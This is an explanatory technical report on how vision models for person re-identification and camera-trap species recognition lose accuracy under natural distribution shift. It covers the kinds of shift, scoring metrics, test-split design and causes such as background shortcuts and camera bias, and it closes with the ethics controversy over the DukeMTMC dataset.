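# Natural distribution shift in deployed vision systems: person re-identification and camera traps

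## What is a natural distribution shift, and how is it measured?

A natural distribution shift is a difference between the images a vision model was trained on and the images it processes in use, caused by real-world conditions rather than by an attacker or an image filter. The place, season, light, clothing or camera may have changed. Person re-identification (re-ID), which means finding images of the same person taken by other cameras, usually from the whole body rather than the face, provides a simple example. Market-1501, a standard training dataset, holds images from six cameras at a supermarket on the campus of Tsinghua University in Beijing. PRID-2011 holds images from two cameras in Graz, Austria. *Benchmarking person re-identification datasets and approaches for practical real-world implementations* (Huaman, Sumari and colleagues, 2022) trained four re-ID methods on the Beijing images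 and tested them on the Graz images with no further training. The share of searches with a correct match among the first ten results fell from 0.99 on new images from Beijing to between 0.23 and 0.40 in Graz.

The Graz images were unaltered, but they were taken from a higher camera angle, had lower resolution, and showed the people, buildings and weather of another city. Ecologists have the same problem with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph animals when triggered by motion or heat. A classifier may identify species well in images from the cameras it was trained on and do much worse on images from a new camera.

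### The parts of a shift

Statistics treats each labelled image as a draw from a joint distribution P(x, y), where x is the image and y its label: a species, or a person's identity. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as the training images. Distribution shift means that they do not:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

The joint distribution factors as both P(x)·P(y | x) and P(y)·P(x | y), so the inequality can have different causes.

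The textbook form of a change in image appearance is covariate shift, in which P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The pictures look different, but any given picture would still get the same label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. Camera traps provide less artificial examples. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues) shows bobcats and coyotes under infrared light at two locations and under white flash at another.

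Class frequencies can also change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a new site may have more boar and fewer deer, though each species looks the same as before. Suppose a boar is twice as likely as a deer to appear as a certain dim shape. At a training site with nine deer to every boar, the odds are 9 to 2 that the shape is a deer, a probability of 82%, so "deer" is the best answer. At a new site with equal numbers of each, the odds are 2 to 1 that it is a boar. A model that still uses the training frequencies will answer "deer" and be wrong on two out of three such images.

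Finally, a system in use may encounter classes that were absent from its training set, so that P_train(y) = 0 but P_use(y) > 0. A classifier with a fixed list of species will usually label an animal of an unlisted species as one of the listed ones. Terminology varies, and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) groups changed class frequencies and unseen classes together as "semantic shift". It is better to distinguish the two, because correcting a model's assumed class frequencies can help where boar outnumber deer but cannot add a label the model never learned.

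In re-ID, even a standard test uses new classes, meaning people who were not in the training set. Market-1501, for example, has 1,501 identities, of which 751 are used for training and the other 750 for testing. A re-ID model therefore compares images with one another instead of choosing from a fixed list of identities.

In real deployments, several conditions usually change at once. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 cropped animal images for *SatoyamaCT* from three Japanese regions where farmland and forest mix. The images from Mie come from high-resolution photographs, and those from Wakayama and Shizuoka come from video. Raccoon dogs dominate in Mie, sika deer and wild boar in Wakayama, and sika deer and macaques in Shizuoka. Only five species had enough images for training, and the rarer species, such as badger, marten and masked palm civet, serve as novel species.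 A model trained in Mie and used in Wakayama therefore faces a different kind of camera, landscape and mix of animals. To remove differences in camera format, Inoshita and colleagues also ran a test on the two video regions alone.

Another way to write the same thing is by domain, a group of images that share a source, such as one city, one dataset or one camera. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts, describe the training data as a weighted mixture of domains:

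P_train = Σ q_train(d) · P_d

where P_d is the distribution of images in domain d and q_train(d) is that domain's share of the training data. The data in use are a mixture of the same form with other weights. If a city district buys forty new cameras, those forty domains had weight zero in training. If it only moves more of its traffic past cameras that were already in the training set, the weights change but no domain is new. Koh and colleagues call the latter subpopulation shift. The harder case, with domains wholly absent from training, is the one this report mostly deals with. Accuracy on new images from the training domains is in-distribution accuracy; accuracy on images from absent domains is out-of-distribution accuracy.

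### Natural shifts, synthetic corruptions and attacks

Much of the research on robustness has used existing images altered by a program. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these synthetic shifts from natural ones, in which the images are unmodified. A photograph taken in fog is an example of a natural shift, while the same scene photographed on a clear day, with fog added by a filter, is a synthetic corruption. The filter changes nothing else, but on a real foggy morning people may also dress differently and different animals may be about.

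In an adversarial attack, someone computes a change to an image to make the model fail. One attack tested by Taori and colleagues could alter each pixel value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. They classified these attacks as synthetic shifts, like fog filters, because both alter pixels. But fog filters simulate bad weather, while an attack requires someone who wants the model to fail.

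The line between natural and synthetic shifts is not always sharp. ImageNet-A is a test set of ordinary, unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a particular network got them wrong. Taori and colleagues counted it as natural, but it is a doubtful case if shifts are defined by their cause, because the selection targeted a model's weaknesses. Such cases are rare in deployment, and the distinction matters mainly for interpreting test results. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

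### How the two systems work

A re-ID system starts from video. A pedestrian detector searches each frame and draws a box around every person, and the system cuts out the boxes. A neural network f then turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that works as coordinates in a space. Training arranges that space so that images of one person lie close together. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, gives the triplet loss that many methods use for this:

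max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α)

Here a is an image of a person, p is another image of the same person, n is an image of someone else, and d is the distance between two images' embeddings. The penalty is zero when n is farther from a than p is, by at least the margin α.

An operator starts a search by supplying a query, which is an image of the person sought. The system computes the distance between the query and every image in the gallery, the collection being searched, and sorts the gallery from nearest to farthest. A human then checks the top of the list.

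The standard benchmarks leave out the early steps. Their query and gallery images are already well cropped, and every query has at least one correct match in the gallery. In live use, the detector may cut off a person's legs or draw a box around a lamp post, and the person sought is usually not in the video. Huaman and colleagues therefore also tested a "live" version, in which the system searches short videos, raises an alert when a crop looks enough like the query, and shows an operator 20 candidates. Two rates measure its performance. The finding rate is the share of videos containing the person in which the system raised an alert and included that person among the candidates. The true validation rate is the share of all alerts in which the person was in the video. When it is low, the operator wastes time on false alerts.

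When heat or motion trips a camera trap's sensor, the camera takes a burst of pictures, from 3 to more than 10 according to *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026). Often the pictures contain no animal. In the iWildCam 2018 data, wind in the trees, passing cars, hikers and other such causes triggered up to 70% of the photographs at a given location. A detector such as MegaDetector, which is freely available, then draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles without identifying species. The system crops the image around each animal box, leaving some margin, and a classifier scores the crop against its list of species. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a British system that Fergus built from MegaDetector and a fine-tuned version of the French DeepFaune classifier. This system gives each image the species name of the most confident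 animal box, and counts the image as empty if no box reaches a confidence of 0.25.

Errors in the detector carry through to the classifier's output. On images from other British sites, Fergus's system gave an animal name to 848 of 2,857 empty frames. When he replaced the classifier with a newer one, the system mislabelled the same 848 frames, because the classifier had no class for "nothing there" and had to assign an animal name to each patch of background.

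### Scoring a search: rank-k and mAP

Rank-k is the share of queries with at least one correct match among the first k results. It doesn't depend on where in the first k results that match appears or where the other correct matches rank, whereas average precision depends on the positions of all the correct matches. For a query with K correct matches in the gallery, average precision is calculated by finding, for each correct match, the fraction of results up to and including that match that are correct, then averaging the K fractions. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these averages over all queries and ranges from 0 to 1.

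Suppose the gallery holds two images of the person being searched for. The model ranks them 1st and 4th in the city where it was trained, but 3rd and 10th in a new city.

| | Training city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the two correct matches | 1 and 4 | 3 and 10 |
| Precision at those ranks | 1/1 and 2/4 | 1/3 and 2/10 |
| Average precision | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Correct match at rank 1? | yes | no |
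| Correct match in the first 5? | yes | yes |
| Correct match in the first 10? | yes | yes |

Average precision has fallen by almost two thirds, but the search still counts as a success at rank-10. Which score is right depends on the job. An operator who looks through ten candidates to find one sighting will find it in both cities, and Huaman and colleagues prefer rank-10 to rank-1 for live use for that reason. Someone reconstructing a person's whole route needs every sighting, and the system does that job much worse in the new city.

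### Scoring a species classifier: macro-F1

Plain accuracy, the share of images with the right label, depends mostly on the common species. If 950 of 1,000 images show deer and 50 show pine martens, a classifier that labels every image "deer" is 95% accurate but mislabels every marten.

Macro-F1 makes this visible. For each species, precision is the share of images labeled as that species that actually show it, and recall is the share of images showing that species that are labeled correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. In the example, deer have a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.97. The marten's F1 is 0, so macro-F1 is 0.49.

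Macro-F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones, so a few images can change it substantially. In Fergus's evaluation of 20,212 images, his first model had an accuracy of 0.888 and a macro-F1 of 0.778. Two of the 14 species, muntjac and red squirrel, had three images each, and the model got all six wrong. The average F1 over the other twelve species was about 0.91. Fergus also scored the same output under a looser rule that accepts any squirrel label for either squirrel species. Accuracy stayed at 0.888, but macro-F1 rose to 0.850, nearly all because of three photographs of red squirrel in a single burst. Inoshita and colleagues found macro-F1 unreliable where a test site has few species, and compared their regions by accuracy instead. It is best to report both scores, along with the number of images per species.

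### Which images to hold back for the test

A score also depends on the choice of test images. The simplest procedure is to shuffle all the images and hold back a share, such as one in ten, for testing. *ClassifyMe*, which describes a field tool for sorting camera-trap images, reports tests on images sampled at random from the same project collections that supplied the training data. Random sampling of this kind overstates accuracy for camera traps, for two reasons.

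Frames in a burst are seconds apart and show the same animal in nearly the same pose, so a random split puts some of them in the training set and their near-copies in the test set. This inflates the test score, because the model has already trained on almost identical pictures. The solution is to keep each burst on one side of the split. Inoshita and colleagues treated frames from one site as a single burst when they were no more than 120 seconds apart. Fergus, whose archive had usable capture records for only 38% of its images, also used an image-comparison model to link similar pictures and assigned each linked group to one side of the split.

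The other reason is the background. A fixed camera photographs the same trees for months, and if most of the animals it photographs are badgers, a model can learn to treat the trees as a sign of a badger. Keeping bursts together doesn't prevent this. After all of Fergus's grouping, 16 to 18% of the held-back images still shared a camera view with a training image. Only a split by site removes the clue, because it puts every picture from a given camera on the same side. *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), compared familiar and new locations directly and reported an error of 19% at familiar ones and 41% at new ones.

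How the data is split determines which parts of the shift a test measures. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020) has 441 camera locations for training and 111 others for testing, but it excludes every image whose class occurred only at the test locations. The test therefore covers new backgrounds and new species frequencies, but not new species. A leave-one-site-out test trains a model on all sites but one and tests it on the remaining site, and this can be repeated for each site. Inoshita and colleagues did this by region and then by camera position within Wakayama, where region and camera format stay the same, so the second test isolates the effect of position.

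For re-ID, the equivalent is a split by dataset. The usual Market-1501 test has new people but the same six cameras as the training set, so it measures in-distribution accuracy. A cross-dataset test trains a model on one dataset and uses it to search another. This is closer to what a buyer would want to know, but it changes several things at once. Market-1501 and PRID-2011 differ in city, resolution and camera height, so a lower score on PRID-2011 does not show which difference caused the drop.

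A split by site is not always the right test. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) deliberately used the same cameras in training and test data, because large long-term projects tend to leave their cameras in place. It kept the paired pictures from each trigger in the same split. Such a project needs to know how well its model will do next year at the same sites, and a test at new sites would underestimate that. It would be a mistake, though, to use accuracy measured at the same cameras to predict accuracy elsewhere.

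A test set from another organisation still needs to be checked for overlap with the training data. Fergus took his test images from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science archive, and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidates (4.8%) were exact copies of pictures in his own archive. He removed every burst that contained a copy. The copies came from 25 of the 51 contributors, whose other images might still come from cameras in the training set. He therefore also reported results for only the 1,850 images from the other 26 contributors.

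The number of sites also limits how precisely a test can estimate accuracy at new sites, however many images it has. Fergus's main test set has twenty thousand pictures from 51 contributors. On that set, under the looser scoring rule, the newest DeepFaune model was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than his own. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.8 to 3.3 points when he resampled bursts, but −0.2 to 4.6 when he resampled contributors as a stand-in for sites. The second interval includes zero, so the test doesn't clearly show that DeepFaune would be more accurate at new sites.

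The usual measure of the loss in accuracy is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy, which only makes sense if both figures come from the same kind of test. Fergus's retrained classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 0.993 on held-back crops from his archive and 0.839 on MammalWeb. But the archive figure covers 28 classes, while the MammalWeb figure covers 14 species and is for whole images, so it includes the detector's mistakes. The difference is therefore due partly to the shift and partly to the change of test.

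A model that loses less accuracy under a shift can still be the less accurate one afterwards. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses less, but an operator choosing between them for the new site would still take the second, which is right slightly more often there. To compare models fairly, they fit a curve through many ordinary models that predicts accuracy after the shift from accuracy before it, and credit a model only with accuracy above that prediction.

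## Why does a model trained in one place fail in another?

A model can lose accuracy at a new site because the background, the camera, the mix of species or the cropping has changed. Several of these usually change together, so only experiments that change one and hold the rest fixed can separate their effects. Researchers have run good experiments of this kind on backgrounds, on the offset each camera adds to a person's embedding, and on the statistics that many networks store from the cameras they were trained on. The evidence that changed species frequencies reduce accuracy is mainly arithmetic, and the evidence that badly placed crops do so is indirect.

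### The background as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but not elsewhere. Suppose a classifier must tell badgers from foxes, which are equally common. In the training images, the background predicts the species correctly 95% of the time, because most badgers walked past woodland cameras and most foxes past field cameras. Body shape predicts it correctly 80% of the time, because it is hard to see in blurred night pictures. The two cues' errors are independent.

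The best way to combine independent cues is to add their log-odds:

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

body shape: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

When the cues disagree, the background is always stronger evidence than the shape. The best possible classifier for these images therefore always predicts the species that usually appears against that background, and it is right 95% of the time. At a new site where both species cross the same clearing, the background carries no information, so the same classifier is right 50% of the time, while one that used only shape would be right 80% of the time.

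Nothing went wrong in training here. The classifier is optimal for the images it had, and more pictures from the same cameras would lead to the same rule. Its confidence is also correct at home and badly wrong at the new site:

| | Confidence | Accuracy at home | Accuracy at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and shape agree | 99% | 99% | 80% |
| Background and shape disagree | 83% | 83% | 20% |

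The result depends on how much information the network can get from the animal itself. Two independent body cues, each 80% reliable, would add up to log-odds of 2.77, less than the background's 2.94, but three would add up to 4.16 and could outweigh it. This kind of error is therefore less likely with a close, well-lit animal than with a small, dark one. Real networks aren't optimal classifiers, though, so how much they depend on the background has to be tested experimentally.

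### Experiments that swap the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They took the photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and grouped them into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and fish. In one test set, each object's new background came from another image of its own class. In the other, the background came from an image of a randomly chosen class. Both sets contain the same objects with the same pasted edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

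The first test set is a control for the effect of cutting and pasting. ResNet-50, a widely used network pre-trained on ImageNet, classified 96.2% of the original images correctly, 82.3% of those with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random ones. Of the 20-point drop between the original images and those with random backgrounds, 14 points came from the cutting and pasting and 6 from the background's class. The loss due to the background's class was 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points across five trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more images explained the difference between the two groups.

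A network trained on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the class, scored 17.3 points higher on the random-background test than a network trained on the original images. Shown backgrounds with no object, it got about 15% right, close to the 11% expected from guessing. This is strong causal evidence, because removing the correlation from the training images removed most of the network's dependence on backgrounds. The network did somewhat worse on the original images, as we would expect from the badger example when a classifier gives up a useful cue.

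For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. They searched for those backgrounds on purpose, so the figure describes a worst case, not the error rate to expect at a new site.

Person re-identification might seem safer, since the person sought walks past different backgrounds. Tian, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating Background-bias for Robust Person Re-identification*, found that it is not. They took an existing network trained jointly on Market-1501 and CUHK03, a dataset from two cameras, and used a second network to separate each person from the background. They then replaced the background in the test images, either with a flat average colour or with one of 100 pictures from the internet. The rank-1 scores fell as follows:

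| Background in the test images | CUHK03 | Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.2% | 79.1% |
| Average colour | 77.2% | 71.1% |
| Random picture | 64.0% | 58.4% |

Tian and colleagues had no set of pasted images with matching backgrounds, so some unknown part of the 23-point drop on CUHK03 comes from the pasting. Two other results suggest that pasting does not account for most of the drop. Their own network, which trained partly on random backgrounds and pooled features from separate body regions, lost only 1.4 points on the same test (92.5% to 91.1%), so the pasted images must have kept most of what identifies a person. A network trained on images with the person blanked out still ranked a correct match first in 37.1% of searches among blanked-out CUHK03 images, though the shape of the hole may have helped.

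The background can make a search return the wrong person, because images of two strangers in front of the same wall can end up closer together in the embedding space than two images of one person in front of different walls. Tian and colleagues point out that the standard datasets hide this problem because all their images come from a few cameras with similar backgrounds.

### Whether newer models still depend on the background

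Those experiments used old networks, but more recent tests have found the same dependence. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds and tested 35 models. These included vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small patches, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions. The researchers used the internal weights of ten trained classifiers to measure how different each object's class was from the class originally in front of the background. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairs of object and background to the most dissimilar, and it declined in all 35 models. Pasting is an unlikely explanation, because all the images compared were composites and the decline persisted after controls for the object's placement and size.

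Bersch and colleagues also removed the object and filled the gap with plausible scenery. Six representative models still ranked the missing object first among ImageNet's thousand classes for an average of 13.3% of the images. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

Natural backgrounds were the main source of the decline, which matters for camera traps because they mostly photograph nature. For some backgrounds, more often human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance. Bersch and colleagues also examined where one vision transformer lost information about the object. In some errors, many image patches still supported the right class but the model's final answer was wrong. A method that went back to the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it. But in most of the extra errors on dissimilar backgrounds,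 few patches supported the right class.

The model families they describe, such as ResNet, ConvNeXt and CLIP, date from 2022 or earlier. *ContextShift* (2026) covers newer object detectors, including YOLO26 and RF-DETR. It placed single objects from 30 classes on other natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. The number of missed objects per image rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell by between 33% and 61%, so the main effect was more missed objects. But accuracy did not fall steadily as the backgrounds became less typical of the object, and some of the loss may come from the act of swapping the background.

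Unaltered photographs avoid the problem of pasting, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of the background. CounterAnimal, as *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, sorted into those with usual backgrounds and those with unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP does significantly worse on the unusual ones. But the two groups show different individual animals, so one group may be harder for other reasons. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on the background cannot explain the whole gap for the models it examined. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example: CLIP can mistake a jaguar for a cheetah even when it bases its answer on the animal rather than the background.

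There is some evidence of improvement. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP more robust than smaller ones. But *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) describes the image encoders of both CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 as vulnerable to correlations between objects and backgrounds. It suggests that backgrounds affect these models because the embedding of a scene is close to the sum of a foreground part and a background part, so a new background moves the embedding even if the animal is the same.

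The closest recent test to re-ID in the field concerns individual jaguars. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, without further training, on 371 photographs from the Brazilian Pantanal. A model should identify a jaguar by its coat pattern, not its background. The researchers tested each model on images with only the animal and on images with the animal removed and the gap filled in, so that its outline wouldn't remain. They then divided each model's mAP on backgrounds by its mAP on animals.

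The ratio ranged from 0.52 to 1.17 across the 16 models. For four of them it was 1.00 or more, so they matched individuals at least as well from the background as from the coat. MiewID-MSv2, a network trained for animal re-ID, had the lowest ratio. DINOv3, a recent general-purpose foundation model, scored between 0.77 and 0.92 depending on the version. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) likewise found that background or silhouette alone could retrieve the right animal more often than chance.

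These ratios show that the embeddings contain background information, but not how much weight it has when the animal is also in the picture. Measuring that would require swapping the background behind the animal. All the models were also weak at the task, with an mAP of at most 0.30 on the full photographs, and a ratio of two low scores can look alarming when neither kind of match works well.

For camera-trap species, the evidence comes from experiments that remove the background. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) reports that Vyskočil and colleagues halved the error at new locations this way. Fergus cites a large comparison in which classifying a detector's crops instead of whole images improved macro-F1 by around 25%. Cropping is the weaker test because it both removes most of the background and enlarges the animal in the network's input, and either change could raise the score.

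### The signature of each camera

Two cameras in the same corridor can produce different pictures of the same coat because they differ in height, exposure, lens and sharpness. These differences affect every image a camera takes. In a re-ID system, they cause an offset in the embedding space, so images from one camera sit closer together than they should.

Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, measured the harm by removing the offset. They took finished models and changed only the embeddings. For an image with embedding f from camera c, they computed

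f̂ = (f − m_c) / σ_c

where m_c is the mean of the embeddings from that camera and σ_c their standard deviation in each dimension. The calculation needs to know which camera took each image, but not who is in it.

Eleven of the twelve models had trained on MSMT17, a dataset from 15 cameras. Correcting for camera offsets raised the mAP of one of these, TransReID, from 0.43 to 0.53 on Market-1501, a dataset it had not trained on. On new images from the MSMT17 cameras, its mAP went from 0.68 to 0.67. The other supervised models showed a similar pattern, with the correction helping only on unfamiliar cameras. Since the images and the networks stayed the same, this is causal evidence that camera offsets reduce accuracy in a new place.

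Song and colleagues conclude that the bias itself is larger on unfamiliar data. Their other measurement supports this less consistently. They clustered the embeddings and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely the clusters matched the cameras. Even clusters that perfectly grouped images by person would score above 0, because different people appear on different cameras. SOLIDER, their strongest supervised model, exceeded that baseline by 2.1 points on the MSMT17 test images but by only 0.9 on Market-1501.

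The correction mainly shifts each camera's embeddings. On CUHK03, subtracting each camera's mean raised one model's mAP from 0.272 to 0.347, and dividing by the standard deviation as well raised it to 0.357. Using one mean and one standard deviation for the whole dataset gave only 0.288. Calculating the means from more than 25 images per camera helped, but using five made the results worse, probably because an average of so few images depends too much on who happened to walk past.

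The camera property that produces the offset is harder to identify. Song and colleagues darkened, blurred and otherwise altered images, and found that darkening moved the embeddings of different people in similar directions, much as a change of camera does. Correcting within groups of images of similar brightness or sharpness also raised accuracy. They couldn't test contrast this way because it hardly varied in their images, and they did not group the images by colour. A separate effect of colour or contrast is plausible, but it is an inference.

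The direction people face also differs between cameras, but it does not explain the whole offset. On images that all show people from the front, the per-camera correction still raised mAP from 0.84 to 0.91. *DART³* (2025) proposes that the cause is essentially the background, which stays constant for a fixed camera and would add a constant shift. The camera's signature would then be partly another form of the background shortcut. This hypothesis is reasonable, and the tests of brightness and sharpness don't exclude it, because both measurements include background pixels.

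Training data can make a model rely more on a camera's signature. Song and colleagues built several training sets, each with 11,821 images of 1,041 people, and varied how many cameras each person appeared in. Accuracy fell as the number of cameras per person fell, and it dropped sharply when each person appeared in only one. With one camera per person, any feature particular to that camera helps to predict the person's identity, just as the woodland helped to predict the badger.

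### Stored normalisation statistics

Many networks carry the averages of their old cameras with them. Inside a network, each layer turns an image into a large set of numbers, or features, and passes them to the next layer. Batch normalisation is a step that keeps each feature on a common scale:

output = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is the feature's value, μ its mean and σ² its variance. The network learns γ and β in training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the batch of images being processed. The network also keeps a running record of them, and after deployment it applies the stored values to every image. This works as long as new images have the same averages as the training images.

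A small example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a feature responds to bright clothing, and over the training cameras it had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A new city has a dim camera A, where the mean is 6, and a bright camera B, where it is 11. The same pale coat is 2 units above the average on each camera. With γ = 1, β = 0 and equal numbers of images from both cameras, the network gets these values for the coat:

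| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value of the coat | 8 | 13 |
| With stored statistics (mean 10, SD 2) | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| With statistics of the new city (mean 8.5, SD 3.2) | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| With statistics of each camera (SD 2) | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With the stored statistics, the same coat looks darker than average in camera A's image and brighter than average in camera B's, so the images seem to show different people. The cameras differ from each other, so one correction for the whole city hardly helps, and only separate statistics for each camera restore the match.

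Zhuang, Wei and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in a real network in *Rethinking the Distribution Gap of Person Re-identification with Camera-based Batch Normalization*. They trained a ResNet-50 on DukeMTMC-reID, another re-ID dataset, and tested it on Market-1501. Rank-1 accuracy was 53.2% with the stored statistics, 55.8% with statistics from all of Market-1501, and 69.5% with separate statistics for each camera. The learned weights were the same in all three tests, so the 16-point increase came from the statistics alone.

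The same kind of network scored 90.2% on Market-1501 when it had also trained there, so the new statistics recovered only 16 of the 37 points lost. Zhuang and colleagues recovered a little more by also normalising per camera during training, which brought rank-1 to 72.7%. They argue that conventional training teaches a network how its particular cameras relate to one another, which is useless elsewhere, and that aligning the cameras first leaves less of this to learn.

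The procedure needs unlabelled images from each new camera. Zhuang and colleagues used ten batches of up to 64 images, though a single batch worked nearly as well. The procedure also slightly reduced accuracy where no correction was needed. On new images from the Duke cameras, switching a conventionally trained network to per-camera statistics lowered rank-1 accuracy from 81.5% to 80.2%.

This mechanism applies to networks that use batch normalisation. Vision transformers mostly normalise each image using its own values, so they store few statistics that can become outdated. But differences between cameras still affect them. TransReID and SOLIDER, both transformers, performed better on unfamiliar cameras when Song and colleagues corrected their final embeddings.

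### A different mix of species

Label shift can cause a classifier to mislabel even fairly clear images, not just dim shapes. If the training data has nine deer for every boar, an image whose features favour boar by 4 to 1 still has odds of 9 to 4 for deer. The classifier gives boar a probability of 31%, when at a site with equal numbers of each it should be 80%. It will label an image "deer" whenever the evidence for boar is weaker than 9 to 1, although at the new site any evidence favouring boar should be enough to label it "boar".

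If only the frequencies have changed, the operator can correct the model's output by multiplying each class's probability by its frequency at the new site, dividing by its frequency in training, and rescaling so that the results add up to one. For boar this gives 0.31 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.54, for deer 0.69 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.38, and after rescaling, the probability of boar is again 80%. The operator has to know or estimate the new frequencies to do this.

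Probability theory leaves little doubt that a change in the species mix can make a model less accurate, but it is less clear how much of the loss at real sites this causes. New camera locations change both the backgrounds and the species mix, so the 41% error that Beery and colleagues measured there does not separate the two effects. A cleaner test would keep the cameras the same and resample the test images to a different species mix.

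The two causes can also combine during training. A network that treats one camera's trees as a sign of boar has learned both how often boar appear there and a background shortcut. Those trees are absent at a new site, and correcting the overall species frequencies will not undo the link the network learned between them and boar. This form of label shift largely does not affect re-ID, because a re-ID model has no fixed classes with expected frequencies.

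### Crops that differ from the training crops

When people draw the boxes for the training images by hand, the head and feet are in much the same place in every crop. A detector's crops are less regular, so a network that has learned to rely on shoes being at the bottom of the image may get a crop with trousers there instead. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Spindle Net* that such misalignment, from detectors or from changes in pose, can be too severe for features to be matched across images.

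The evidence that the detector matters is indirect. Song and colleagues grouped images by both crop area and camera, and correcting the embeddings within these groups raised mAP by about 0.015 over correcting by camera alone. So crop size does affect the embedding. But crop size also depends on the person's distance from the camera, so the result doesn't isolate the detector's effect.

Xiao and colleagues found a related cue in object classification. They trained a network on objects against black backgrounds, so it could not learn from scenery. On images with the object's bounding box removed, it still got about 23% right, compared with 11% for guessing, apparently by using the size of the missing box. A classifier that uses box size could misclassify objects when another detector draws looser boxes.

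One could measure the effect directly by running the same model on the same frames twice, first with hand-drawn boxes and then with the detector's. Training on crops from the detector the system will use avoids much of the mismatch. It does not help when the detector behaves differently at the new site, for example by drawing boxes around patches of undergrowth, as happened with the 848 empty frames in Fergus's evaluation.

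## How much accuracy does person re-identification lose in a new city?

A re-ID model trained on a single dataset loses most of its accuracy on images from another city. Huaman and colleagues (2022) found that mean average precision (mAP) averaged 0.80 for models trained on images from the same cameras used in the test, and 0.24 for models trained on whichever other single dataset gave the best results. Methods from 2024 that train on several datasets reach 0.80 on one unfamiliar dataset but only 0.28 on another. Most of this evidence comes from four datasets.

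### The standard datasets

| Dataset | Where the images come from | Cameras | People | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Supermarket at Tsinghua University, Beijing | 6 | 1,501 | 32,668 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | Duke University campus, Durham, North Carolina | 8 | 1,404 | 36,411 |
| CUHK03 | Campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong | 2 | 1,467 | 14,097 |
| MSMT17 | Indoor and outdoor scenes, at different times and in different weather | 15 | 4,101 | 126,441 |

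Some papers give DukeMTMC-reID 1,812 people, because its gallery also contains 408 people who match no query.

The first three datasets come from university campuses, so a test in a "new city" often means a test at another university. The datasets also differ in image quality and in how the bounding boxes were drawn, which have little to do with the city. Huaman and colleagues describe the Market-1501 images as detailed and well lit, the Duke images as lower in resolution, and the CUHK03 images as sharp but dark. A detector drew the boxes for Market-1501, and people removed the bad ones. People drew the Duke boxes by hand, and CUHK03 has hand-labelled and detected versions.

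Duke University took the DukeMTMC website down on 25 April 2019, after media reports prompted its ethics board to investigate. According to the university's vice president for public affairs, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), the board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space", with the data available only on request. The researchers filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. In a letter to the newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the work, confirmed both departures and apologised to the people recorded. Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, found that papers from Chinese military institutions and from companies linked to the surveillance of Uyghurs had used the data.

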